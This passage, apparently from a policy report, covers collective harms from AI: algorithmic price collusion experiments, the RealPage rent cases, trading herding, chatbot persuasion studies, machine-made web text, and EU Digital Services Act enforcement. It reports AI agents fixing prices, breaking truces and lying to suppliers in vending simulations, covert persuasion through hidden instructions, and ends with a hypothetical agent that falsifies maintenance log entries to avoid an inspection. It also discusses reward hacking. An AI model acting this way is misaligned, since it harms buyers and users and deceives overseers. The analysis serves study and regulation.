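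The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, adopted in 2022, fits accidents of this sort better, although it isn't about AI. It generally applies to medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, banking, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure, which includes cloud providers. They must manage the risks to their networks and report significant incidents, meaning those that cause, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others. The organisation must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and, as a rule, a final report within a month of the notification. Under a 2024 regulation, a cloud provider has had a significant incident if one of its services is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes.

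Under NIS2, a service disruption can be reportable whether a storm, a careless engineer or an AI agent caused it, even if it is reversible. A large cloud provider in Europe would have to report an outage like the one the Financial Times described if the outage met the threshold, but a firm as small as PocketOS would usually be exempt.

NIS2 puts these duties on the organisation that suffers the incident. In a case like Hugging Face's, the victim would have to file the report, but the directive would not require the developer whose models broke in to report the harm to the victim's network. The early warning must also state whether the organisation suspects unlawful or malicious acts. Hugging Face suspected a crime and went to the police, but its chief executive later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

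## Market-wide effects of pricing and trading systems

Pricing and trading systems can harm a whole market without deciding anything about a person, even when each system works as its owner intended. Sellers' pricing software can learn to keep prices high without any agreement among the sellers, so every buyer pays a little too much. Trading software at many firms can react to the same news in the same way and turn a modest fall in prices into a crash.

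### How prices stay high without an agreement

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Either one could win most of the other's customers by cutting its price by a cent. But if the other station would match the cut within the hour, the gain would soon end and both would earn less than before. Two owners who understand this may keep their prices high without speaking. Economists call this tacit collusion, and since about 2020 they have been testing whether software arrives at it on its own.

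To measure it, they compare sellers' profits with two benchmarks. The competitive profit is what a seller earns when every seller charges the price that is best for it, given what the others charge. The monopoly profit is what each would earn if a single owner set all the prices. The collusion index is the share of the gap between them that the sellers have captured:

collusion index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

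An index of 0 means the sellers earn what they would under ordinary competition, and an index of 1 means they earn as much as a monopolist would. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a simulated market with four sellers, whose product costs each of them 1.00 to supply. The competitive price is 1.33, which gives each seller a profit of 0.0815 per round. The monopoly price is 2.05, which gives each seller 0.2011. If the sellers in one run earn 0.17 on average, the index is (0.17 − 0.0815) / (0.2011 − 0.0815), or about 0.74, which means they have captured roughly three quarters of the extra profit a monopoly would bring.

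The same market shows why high prices ought to be unstable. If one seller cuts its price to 1.50 while its three rivals stay at the monopoly price, its profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34 and each rival's falls to 0.08. So high prices last only if something, such as the prospect of a price war, deters sellers from undercutting.

The index also falls when sellers charge far more than a monopolist would, because customers then buy nothing. A low score is therefore not always good for buyers.

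### The experiments

Most of this work began with an experiment in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). The sellers were programs that used Q-learning, an older technique in which a program tries out prices, keeps estimating how profitable each one is in each situation, and gradually favours the best. Although the programs could not communicate, they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, the others cut theirs for a while to punish it, then gradually returned to the high price. The result held when the researchers varied costs, demand and the number of sellers.

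Many economists doubted that this mattered in practice. Q-learning needs a long and expensive training period, and a competitor can exploit a program that is still learning. Language models don't have the first problem because they are already trained.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) therefore put two GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. In each round, an agent saw its own sales and profits and both sellers' prices for up to the last 100 rounds, along with notes it had written to itself. Each agent was told to maximise long-run profit. Its instructions did not mention collusion or price wars, or reveal that the rival was also a machine.

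The experiment compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. One included a reminder that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the other included a note that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to clearly higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. A shop owner could easily write either instruction without considering competition law.

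The agents often mentioned avoiding price wars in their written reasoning, though a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. To check, the researchers rewound some runs and replaced an agent's notes with notes from another run that advised against a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices, which is decent evidence that the worry about price wars helped raise prices. In an August 2026 update to the paper, the main results also held for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

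Lee's experiment is more realistic in one respect, because real competitors often buy their software from different companies. He tested 11 combinations of cheap models from four providers in his four-seller market, running each combination 20 times for 200 rounds. Four copies of Claude captured 79% of the extra monopoly profit and four copies of Gemini 72%, against 24% for DeepSeek. Four copies of GPT captured none of it because of the quirk in the index. They weren't competing, and their prices drifted above even the monopoly level and never settled.

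Mixing the models did not reliably help buyers. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than expected from the single-model markets, because Gemini opened with the highest price and the others settled a few cents below it. Gemini earned less than Claude or DeepSeek in those markets, so a regulator who pursued whichever seller raised the price first would be targeting one that gained relatively little from it.

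### Cartels in a simulated vending business

The agents in these experiments could not talk to each other. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a simulation in which each model manages a vending machine for a simulated year. In the "arena" version, several models compete at one location and can email each other.

Some recent models used email to fix prices. In one game, the models were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. After the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes. Because customers saved only a cent a bottle, the price cut helped them far less than it hurt the other sellers.

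Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it also broke 11 truces, while GPT broke two and Kimi, a Chinese model, broke one. At one point it wrote that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, but it later moved towards similar schemes, such as dividing up the products. An earlier model, Claude Fable 5, formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations, according to the company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

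The newer models did better in the September 2026 tests. Claude Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part, and neither GPT-6 Sol nor Grok 4.7 colluded, though all three lied to their suppliers. Developers can evidently train a model not to join an explicit cartel, at least in a simulation. The tests are weaker evidence about tacit collusion, because a model that refuses every invitation to fix prices might still avoid starting a price war when that benefits its owner.

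### Does learned collusion survive outside the laboratory?

Sceptics have a good case that collusion between pricing agents in laboratory markets often doesn't carry over to real ones. The laboratory markets have few sellers, stable demand and no new entrants, and in many of them every seller runs the same program with the same instructions. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) relaxes some of these conditions one at a time, using agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1. Its "patient" agents are instructed to care about profits over a long period.

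| Sellers in the market | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| Two patient agents, one on a larger model than the other | 21% |

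Most of the differences weakened collusion. A short-sighted seller can't credibly threaten a long price war, and a seller that can't see its rival's past prices can't tell when the rival has undercut it. With five sellers, the agents never sustained high prices.

Older types of learning program look even less threatening in some markets. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a harsher setting in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. They paired seven standard learning programs in every combination. Of the 21 pairings that excluded one program that tended to keep prices high, 20 had reached competitive prices after ten million rounds.

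Some of the evidence for worrying comes from the same two papers. Keppo and colleagues' agents did better with three sellers than with two, and giving one seller a larger model made almost no difference, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. In Lee's four-seller markets, mixing models made collusion significantly lower than in the average single-model market only when each seller used a different model. Keppo and colleagues report how far prices rose and Lee reports a share of monopoly profit, so their four-seller figures aren't directly comparable. In Bichler and colleagues' harsh market, language models sometimes kept prices high where the standard programs had not.

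The outcome there depended on how the seller had set up the model. Agents that chose one price per round and saw the raw history of their rivals' prices sustained high prices against copies of themselves. Agents that worked from summaries of their own profits, and only occasionally revised a range of prices, drifted towards competition. This should worry regulators somewhat, because a shop that tries two set-ups and keeps the more profitable one could pick the collusive one by accident, without understanding how it works.

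Some evidence also comes from real markets, though it concerns older software. Lee cites work by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations, which found that in places with only two stations, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This is roughly what we would expect from tacit collusion, and it is hard to explain if the software merely helped each station set better prices.

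No comparable field study exists for language models. Keppo and colleagues say this is because firms only recently began using them for pricing. Fish and colleagues list Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among the early adopters. The experiments make it fairly clear that current models can keep prices up without an agreement, but no one yet knows how often they do so in a market with many sellers, changing costs and impatient managers.

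### A small overcharge on every rent

Even a small effect on prices can add up to a lot of money. Suppose landlords' software raises rents by 2% across a city with 500,000 rented flats, where the normal rent is $1,500 a month. Each tenant pays an extra $30 a month, and together they pay an extra $180 million a year.

This is a diffuse harm, meaning one spread over so many people that each person's share is small or invisible. A tenant can't detect the extra $30 a month by comparing her rent with that of similar flats nearby, because those rents have also risen by 2%. Even if she found out, the $360 she loses each year would not pay for a lawyer.

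Laws about unfair treatment don't help a tenant when software sets the same raised rent for whoever takes the flat, because nobody has treated her differently from anyone else. A 2025 New York law, for example, requires sellers to disclose when an algorithm has set a price using the customer's personal data, so it doesn't apply to her rent.

Colorado's SB 26-189 covers decisions about the terms of a lease only if they are decisions about a consumer. A system that sets the rent of flat 4B from vacancy rates and neighbourhood rents has probably made a decision about the flat rather than about a consumer. It may have set the rent before anyone applied, without processing anyone's personal data. Under the law, the tenant whose deposit doubled because a model rated her as a risk would get an explanation, but the 500,000 tenants paying the extra $30 would get nothing.

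### RealPage and the need for an agreement

Competition law is an alternative that protects buyers whether or not a seller has singled them out, but a violation usually requires an agreement. The Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, and the EU's main rule covers agreements and "concerted practices". Under both, a seller may generally watch its rivals' prices and respond independently. The two petrol stations are therefore doing nothing illegal, and the same is probably true of two pricing agents that have learned to behave like them.

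Lawsuits against RealPage, a Texas company that sells rent-setting software, have tested what counts as an agreement among landlords. Landlords gave RealPage private data about their leases, and its software recommended rents to them. In late 2022 and early 2023, renters filed a series of class actions against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators. The renters argued that the landlords had conspired through RealPage, even if they never spoke to each other.

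Those cases have now ended in a settlement. A federal court in Tennessee approved it, according to a 15 October filing reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). According to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the fund is $359,925,000, and the class includes anyone who paid rent on a property covered by the software at any time between 18 October 2018 and 21 November 2025. The defendants also agreed to change their business practices. They deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide whether they had broken the law.

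The renters' loss was what Smuha calls a collective harm. A class action let their lawyers combine claims that no renter would bring alone. This worked because there was one company to sue, a list of properties that used its software, and data-sharing that could count as an agreement.

Public authorities brought cases of their own. The US Department of Justice and several states sued RealPage and a number of landlords in North Carolina. RealPage agreed to settle with the department in November 2025, on terms that restrict its use of competitors' private data. Landlords have been settling since:

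- LivCor, a subsidiary of the investment firm Blackstone, agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*.
- The property manager Willow Bridge followed in July 2026, as Law360's *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims* reports.
- In a separate case, the District of Columbia reached settlements worth $9.3 million with two more landlords in September, according to Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*.

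So many defendants settled that the courts have given little guidance on when using shared software amounts to an agreement. Some states have written their own rules. California's AB 325, in effect since January 2026, prohibits using a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing others to adopt the prices it recommends. The law makes it easier for a plaintiff to start a case, but it still applies mostly where there is some kind of agreement. New York went further for housing. Its 2025 law prohibits landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents with software that collects data from several landlords and recommends prices to them. The law's wording might even cover a landlord's own AI agent that gathers rivals' advertised rents.

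Under US federal law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can challenge "unfair methods of competition" even when competitors have made no agreement, and it has used that power against Amazon. In the *Stanford Law Review*, Schwartz (2026) describes the FTC's complaint as alleging that an Amazon tool called Project Nessie automatically raised prices and kept them high if competitors followed, which brought in over a billion dollars of extra profit. The FTC did not plead that Nessie violated the Sherman Act, presumably because Amazon's competitors had never agreed to anything. If the FTC's theory succeeds, it could plausibly cover a pricing agent that does the same thing. It would fit less well where several agents drift into high prices without being designed to.

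An AI agent that emails its rivals to propose a price floor, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, is in principle an easier case for cartel investigators. The emails are the sort of evidence they look for, and the company that deployed the agent would have trouble denying responsibility for them. Fish and colleagues quote a Justice Department official, Daniel Glad, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

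### Trading systems that react alike

In financial markets the more familiar danger is a sudden fall. If traders use different methods, some buy while others sell, and many of their mistakes cancel out. If they all use similar models trained on similar data, the same signal leads them all to sell. The price drops, which triggers more selling, either because the models respond to the drop itself or because it breaches the firms' limits on losses. Each firm may be acting prudently, since it is often right to sell in a falling market.

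The best-known example of software speeding up a crash is the flash crash of 6 May 2010. A large fund used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures. The program based its selling rate on recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and quickly sold them on to each other, which raised the volume, and the program responded by selling faster. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within minutes. A five-second pause in futures trading halted the slide in that market.

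One firm's software can cause large losses without any herding. The American broker Knight Capital installed new code on only seven of its eight servers, and on 1 August 2012 an obsolete function on the eighth began sending orders. In 45 minutes, Knight made millions of unintended trades and lost more than $460 million.

Both cases involved fairly simple programs, and regulators now worry that more capable AI will make herding more likely. The Bank of England's April 2025 *Financial Stability in Focus* warned that advanced AI trading strategies could lead firms to take increasingly correlated positions and act alike under stress, amplifying shocks. PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading* says this is partly because many firms may rely on the same models or data. It also reports that the International Monetary Fund has named herding among the top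 risks from generative AI in capital markets.

A committee of the British Parliament later accused the Bank of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, rejected this in a letter of 1 April 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported that the Bank was running scenario analysis and simulations, and that its tests would focus on herding that could amplify selloffs. The Bank was also working with other countries' authorities to understand how AI agents might affect trading.

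These warnings are about what could happen, and none of them identifies a crash that AI herding has already caused. The Bank also expects AI to make markets more efficient in normal times. The two effects are compatible, since a market in which every firm processes news quickly and in the same way might be calmer on most days but less stable in a crisis.

### What trading rules require

Trading law depends much less on who was harmed than the other laws in this section do. In the EU, a firm that trades by algorithm must test its systems, limit the orders they can send and have a "kill switch" that cancels all its outstanding orders at once. Exchanges must be able to halt or restrict trading when prices move sharply. In the US, brokers with direct access to an exchange must have automatic checks that block orders which look erroneous or exceed preset financial limits. The Securities and Exchange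 Commission fined Knight $12 million in 2013 for breaking that rule, without having to show that Knight had wronged any investor or that its software had made a decision about one.

These rules apply to any trading by algorithm, so they cover both an AI agent and a program like the one the fund used in 2010. By contrast, the AI Act's high-risk list covers credit scoring and the pricing of individuals' life and health insurance, but not trading.

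The rules for firms are better suited to a case like Knight's than to herding. A firm can test whether its own system sends absurd orders, but it can't test how that system will interact with its competitors' systems, whose workings are secret. A hundred firms could each pass their tests and still all sell at the same moment. Exchange-wide halts help with this because they stop trading whatever the cause. The pause in 2010 suggests that even a very short halt can work. But halts start only after prices have begun to fall, and a pause might not help if the same models generate the same orders when trading resumes.

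## Effects on the information that everyone shares

People rely on common sources of information, such as market prices, the web, scientific journals and, increasingly, a handful of chatbots. AI can degrade these sources in at least three ways. A chatbot can push the opinions of millions of users slightly in one direction. Machine-made text can crowd out better material or make it harder to find. And if many people ask a few similar models their questions, they may all get the same wrong answer.

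An individual-decision test covers none of this, and Colorado's law expressly excludes advertising, search and content moderation.

### What AI can do in one conversation

To measure persuasion, researchers ask people how much they agree with a political statement, have them talk to someone who argues for it, and ask again. They compare the results with a control group that talked about something non-political.

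*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 people that tested AI models against increasingly skilled humans. The debaters among them had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, on a scale of 0 to 100 |
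|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters, after coaching on the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 10 |
| AI without those limits | about 13 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Without restrictions, it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and listeners mostly could not tell them apart. A persuasive chatbot could therefore spread many errors even if its operator only wanted to win the argument.

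In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for a conversation with a professional canvasser.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. Still, 1.9 points is a lot to remain after a single conversation. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

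### Eight weeks of covert argument

Researchers paid the participants in these experiments to hear an argument. In ordinary life, a message has to reach people before it can persuade them. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) argued in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks* that any estimate of the danger must include both steps.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured both in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, with a real incident in mind. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated topics such as baseball. A company could do something similar more subtly with one hidden instruction.

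The researchers built their own chatbot platform and let people get used to it for four weeks. They then divided 3,160 of them at random into three groups for eight weeks:

- The first group used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against the user's existing view on universal basic income whenever the topic fitted naturally.
- The second group used the ordinary chatbot throughout.
- The third group also used the ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

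Eight weeks of covert argument from a chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary), while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues also treated a question about a payment of $1,500 a month as a hypothetical vote, counting neutral answers as votes against. By that measure, the covert chatbot shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation shifted it by 21.

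The covert chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never came across the subject, even after the researchers added economic news stories and suggested topics to create more chances to bring it up.

Lack of exposure doesn't explain the whole result, though. Among people who received the argument because of the hidden instruction, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. Participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for the argument received it more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. A passing remark in a chat about household budgets is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

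Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to recommend it. A company could make its chatbot argue harder, but more users would then notice the bias.

The experiment may understate what a determined company could do, because the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions and did not train it to persuade. But it may also overstate the effect, because they chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views and paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. I expect the reasons for overstatement to matter more in a national election, where most voters already have a side.

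### Why 1 point of opinion is not 1 point of votes

The experiment doesn't support the calculation that a chatbot with 50 million users in one country could sway one per cent of them by quietly arguing for one side. That would be 500,000 people, enough to decide many elections.

The 95% confidence interval for the effect on the imaginary ballot runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect could be zero. The chatbot also argued against whatever each participant already believed, so it pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions. A real campaign pushes everyone the same way and gains nothing from people who already agree with it.

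Changing someone's opinion about a policy also doesn't necessarily change their vote, since people choose between candidates for many reasons and some don't vote at all. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports no evidence of a correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour. The covert effect was largest, at 0.099 standard deviations, among people who had had an opening for the argument within a day of the final survey, which suggests that it fades quickly. Rival campaigns would also respond to attempts to persuade voters.

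Small effects on many people can still produce votes. In a 2010 experiment on 61 million Facebook users, Bond and colleagues checked public voting records and estimated that a message encouraging people to vote had produced about 340,000 extra votes. The message did not argue for a side, but the researchers measured actual voting, which nobody has yet done for covert persuasion by a chatbot. Velez and colleagues say that an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election.

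### Machine-made text in common sources

Shared information becomes polluted when people use a model to produce web pages, papers or reports faster than anyone can check them. Readers then have to find the good material among the rest. Researchers can measure how much of a source is machine-made, but it is harder to measure how much worse off its readers are.

Even the first measurement needs care, because AI detectors make mistakes. If the error rates are known, there is a simple correction:

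true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If a detector flags 22% of pages, catches 90% of AI text and wrongly flags 5% of human text, the true share of AI pages is (22 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 20%. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a more elaborate version of this calculation on 5.1 million web pages in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They let the error rates vary with factors such as language and type of site, and used pages from before 2022, when there was very little AI text, to estimate the rate of false alarms.

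Researchers found that about 24% of the pages in their August 2026 sample of the web contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before. Almost four fifths of the growth came from the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses and local organisations. Among the most connected sites, the share was 11.6%.

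These figures sound worse than they are, because a hairdresser's site where a chatbot tidied up the opening hours counts the same as a site full of invented medical advice. People also spend much of their time on well-connected sites. Visokay and colleagues cite an analysis by the marketing firm Graphite, which found that the AI share of newly published English-language articles levelled off from early 2025. The two results are compatible, because the total share keeps rising as long as new pages contain more AI text than old ones.

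In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) used words that language models overuse to estimate how many abstracts were written with a model's help. They put the share at no less than 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024. Many of the writers were presumably just improving their English, so this estimate, too, measures use rather than harm.

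The damage is clearer in software bug reports, because a maintainer has to investigate each one. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, wrote in July 2025 that about 20% of the security reports the project received were AI "slop", and that only about 5% of that year's reports had identified a real vulnerability. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. But researchers using AI tools had also found dozens of real bugs in curl, so the problem was unchecked reports rather than the use of AI itself.

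### Does polluted text damage later models?

Developers train new models partly on web text, including pages written by earlier models. This could cause "model collapse", in which each generation learns from the last one's output, loses rare words and facts, and passes on its mistakes.

The usual experiment trains a chain of models. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) describes chains of seven GPT-2 generations, with the share of machine-made training text ranging from none to all. The chain with no machine-made text shows how much of any change comes from repeated training alone. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and the paper leaves open whether its patterns hold for larger models.

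The risk of model collapse depends largely on whether machine-made text replaces human text or is added to it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that models avoided collapse when the original data stayed in the mix. The web is closer to that case, since old pages mostly remain available. *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-made training data, reported an experiment in which contamination caused no loss of accuracy but aggressive filtering risked throwing out useful text. Total collapse therefore looks unlikely, though a gradual loss of unusual material would be harder to notice.

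### Many people, one answer

When many people ask similar questions and a few similar models answer them, the variety of ideas in circulation can shrink, even if every answer is well written and nobody intends to persuade anyone. Researchers measure this convergence by comparing the meaning of different models' answers or by checking how often models make the same mistake.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time. Most of the answers were versions of two ideas, that time is a river and that time is a weaver. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models were both wrong on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If two models picked wrong answers at random on a question with four options, they would agree a third of the time.

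As in trading, shared mistakes don't cancel out. They are also harder to notice. A person who hears conflicting answers has a reason to check, but if two chatbots from different companies agree, she may take that as confirmation even if both have learned the same error.

However, similar outputs from models don't always make people's ideas more alike. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2025), over 800 people thought of new uses for everyday objects after seeing examples. When many of the examples came from ChatGPT, the group's ideas became more varied, though not individually better. The evidence that models produce similar outputs is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that they make populations think alike.

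### The National Board of Trade's argument

In April 2026 Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) argued in *Collective Societal Risks* that European law does not adequately cover effects like these. The Board notes that EU rules mostly respond to illegal content, defective products or harm to an identifiable person. Ranking, recommendation and nudging usually involve none of these. Each recommendation is lawful and has almost no effect on its own, but millions of them, all optimised for the same response, may change what a population believes or buys. No authority has a clear mandate to deal with their combined effect.

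One of the Board's examples is "SkinnyTok". When a user pauses on a video about weight loss, the system treats the pause as a sign of interest. She soon sees a stream of increasingly extreme dieting videos, all of which may be legal, and sees medical advice less often.

The Board distinguishes this from the effect of chatbots, which it says give broadly similar answers to everyone and may present contested knowledge as settled. This description of convergence is fair but somewhat out of date, because popular chatbots now often draw on a user's earlier conversations. The Board also acknowledges that researchers still disagree about the size of effects such as filter bubbles, which matters to the case for acting on its legal argument, though not to the argument itself.

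### What Article 34 has produced so far

The EU's Digital Services Act is the obvious test of the Board's argument. Article 34 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services, meaning risks to a whole system and not just to one part of it. These risks include "actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes" (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Article 35 requires the companies to reduce the risks they find, and fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

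Both articles can apply without illegal content, a decision about a person or a named victim, so lawful influence is within the Act's scope. The Board concedes this in a footnote and attributes the weakness to enforcement. The Act does not specify how much gradual damage to public debate would oblige anyone to act.

Enforcement has moved closer to what the Board wants. On 6 November 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly dealt with "rabbit holes", in which its feed keeps recommending similar videos about topics such as sadness or body image. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* attributes the harm to endless, repeated exposure, which is almost the same as the SkinnyTok example.

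The case also shows how little a risk assessment can reveal. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 report. TikTok breaks up runs of similar videos but doesn't disclose in the report how much repetition it allows. To support its rating of the remaining risk as "Medium", TikTok cited removals of videos that broke its rules. Those figures don't cover the repeated videos that create a rabbit hole, because those videos comply with the rules.

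Other recent cases are further from the Board's concern. On 3 December the Commission made a preliminary finding against Meta over scam advertisements (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Fraud is already illegal, and its victims can measure their losses. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), a review for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, focuses on children's safety and addictive design. In December 2024 the Commission opened an investigation into TikTok's handling of election risks, after a Romanian court annulled a presidential election. But the TikTok and Meta findings of late 2026 are about harm to users' health and finances, not elections or public debate.

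The next test will be ChatGPT, which the European Commission designated as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, giving OpenAI until January 2027 to comply (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation rests on the search function, and that it is unclear whether ordinary chat counts as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess. If it doesn't, the duty might not cover covert persuasion of the kind Velez and colleagues tested whenever the chatbot isn't searching the web.

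Two of the mechanisms fit Article 34 less well than persuasion does. Most of the growth in machine-made web text comes from small sites far below the size threshold, although the search engines that rank them are above it. Each company also assesses its own service, so an assessment of ChatGPT wouldn't necessarily show that a competitor's model makes the same mistakes.

### Free speech

Critics can reasonably object that a duty to protect public debate gives officials power over it. Someone must decide which lawful opinions are damaging, and a government will be tempted to choose the opinions of its opponents. A platform facing a large fine may also suppress lawful posts to be safe. The Board itself says that rules on behavioural harm raise concerns about freedom of expression. It contrasts the EU with China, which can intervene against lawful but harmful influence because the state controls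 what people see.

The usual reply is that the law can regulate a service's design and scale without regulating its content. *Explaining systemic risk* (Rijo, 2026) describes Articles 34 and 35 as shifting attention from content to the systems that distribute it. Several of the Act's other duties clearly leave content alone. Very large platforms must offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, publish a database of their advertisements and give researchers access to data, whatever opinions their users express.

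The reply is less convincing for rabbit holes. A platform could limit repetition on every subject, including football, but the Commission is concerned about particular subjects, and TikTok has to identify videos on those subjects before it can limit how often they repeat. Doing the same for politics would mean classifying people's views, and the critics' objection is strongest there.

A rule on covert persuasion by chatbots could avoid most of this difficulty by requiring companies to disclose any instruction to argue for a political position, whatever the position. Velez and colleagues also suggest independent audits that ask a chatbot the same questions over time. An auditor could detect a sudden change in its answers about basic income without deciding whether basic income is a good idea.

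## Sabotage of an organisation's internal work

An organisation's employees share information such as code, records, research results and test reports, and they build on it without rechecking all of it. If an AI agent corrupts a small part, people elsewhere in the organisation will rely on the corrupted material, and the damage may appear months later in a department that never used the agent.

### Three altered entries

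Suppose a factory uses an AI agent to keep the maintenance log for its cooling pumps. Technicians send in notes, and the agent enters each one as either a fault or routine wear. If the log reaches 10 faults in a month, an alert sounds and an engineer inspects the pumps. In March the technicians report 12 true faults, but the agent enters three of them as routine. The log shows nine faults and no alert sounds. (Two altered entries would have left the count at 10, and the engineer would have come.)

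The engineer sees few problems logged that month and postpones the inspection. The purchasing department orders fewer spare parts, and a second factory with the same pumps copies the first one's inspection schedule. They are all acting sensibly on the number they have. When a pump fails at the second factory in June, correcting the log won't repair it, and investigators will start with that pump, where nothing points to three entries in another factory's log.

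No entry in the log concerns a person, so a test based on decisions about individuals would not cover the agent. A worker injured by the failing pump would be in the same position as the clinic's patient in the earlier example.

### Sabotage, error and shortcuts

The agent could have produced those three entries in different ways. It might have misread the technicians' abbreviations, which would be an ordinary error. Or its developer might have rewarded it in training for logs that passed an automatic check, and it might have learned that entries marked "routine" rarely failed. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that a model gets a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Sabotage occurs when a misaligned model deliberately corrupts its assigned work or the systems it can access. The agent would be a saboteur if, for example, it had objected to shutting down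 the pumps and altered the entries to prevent an inspection.

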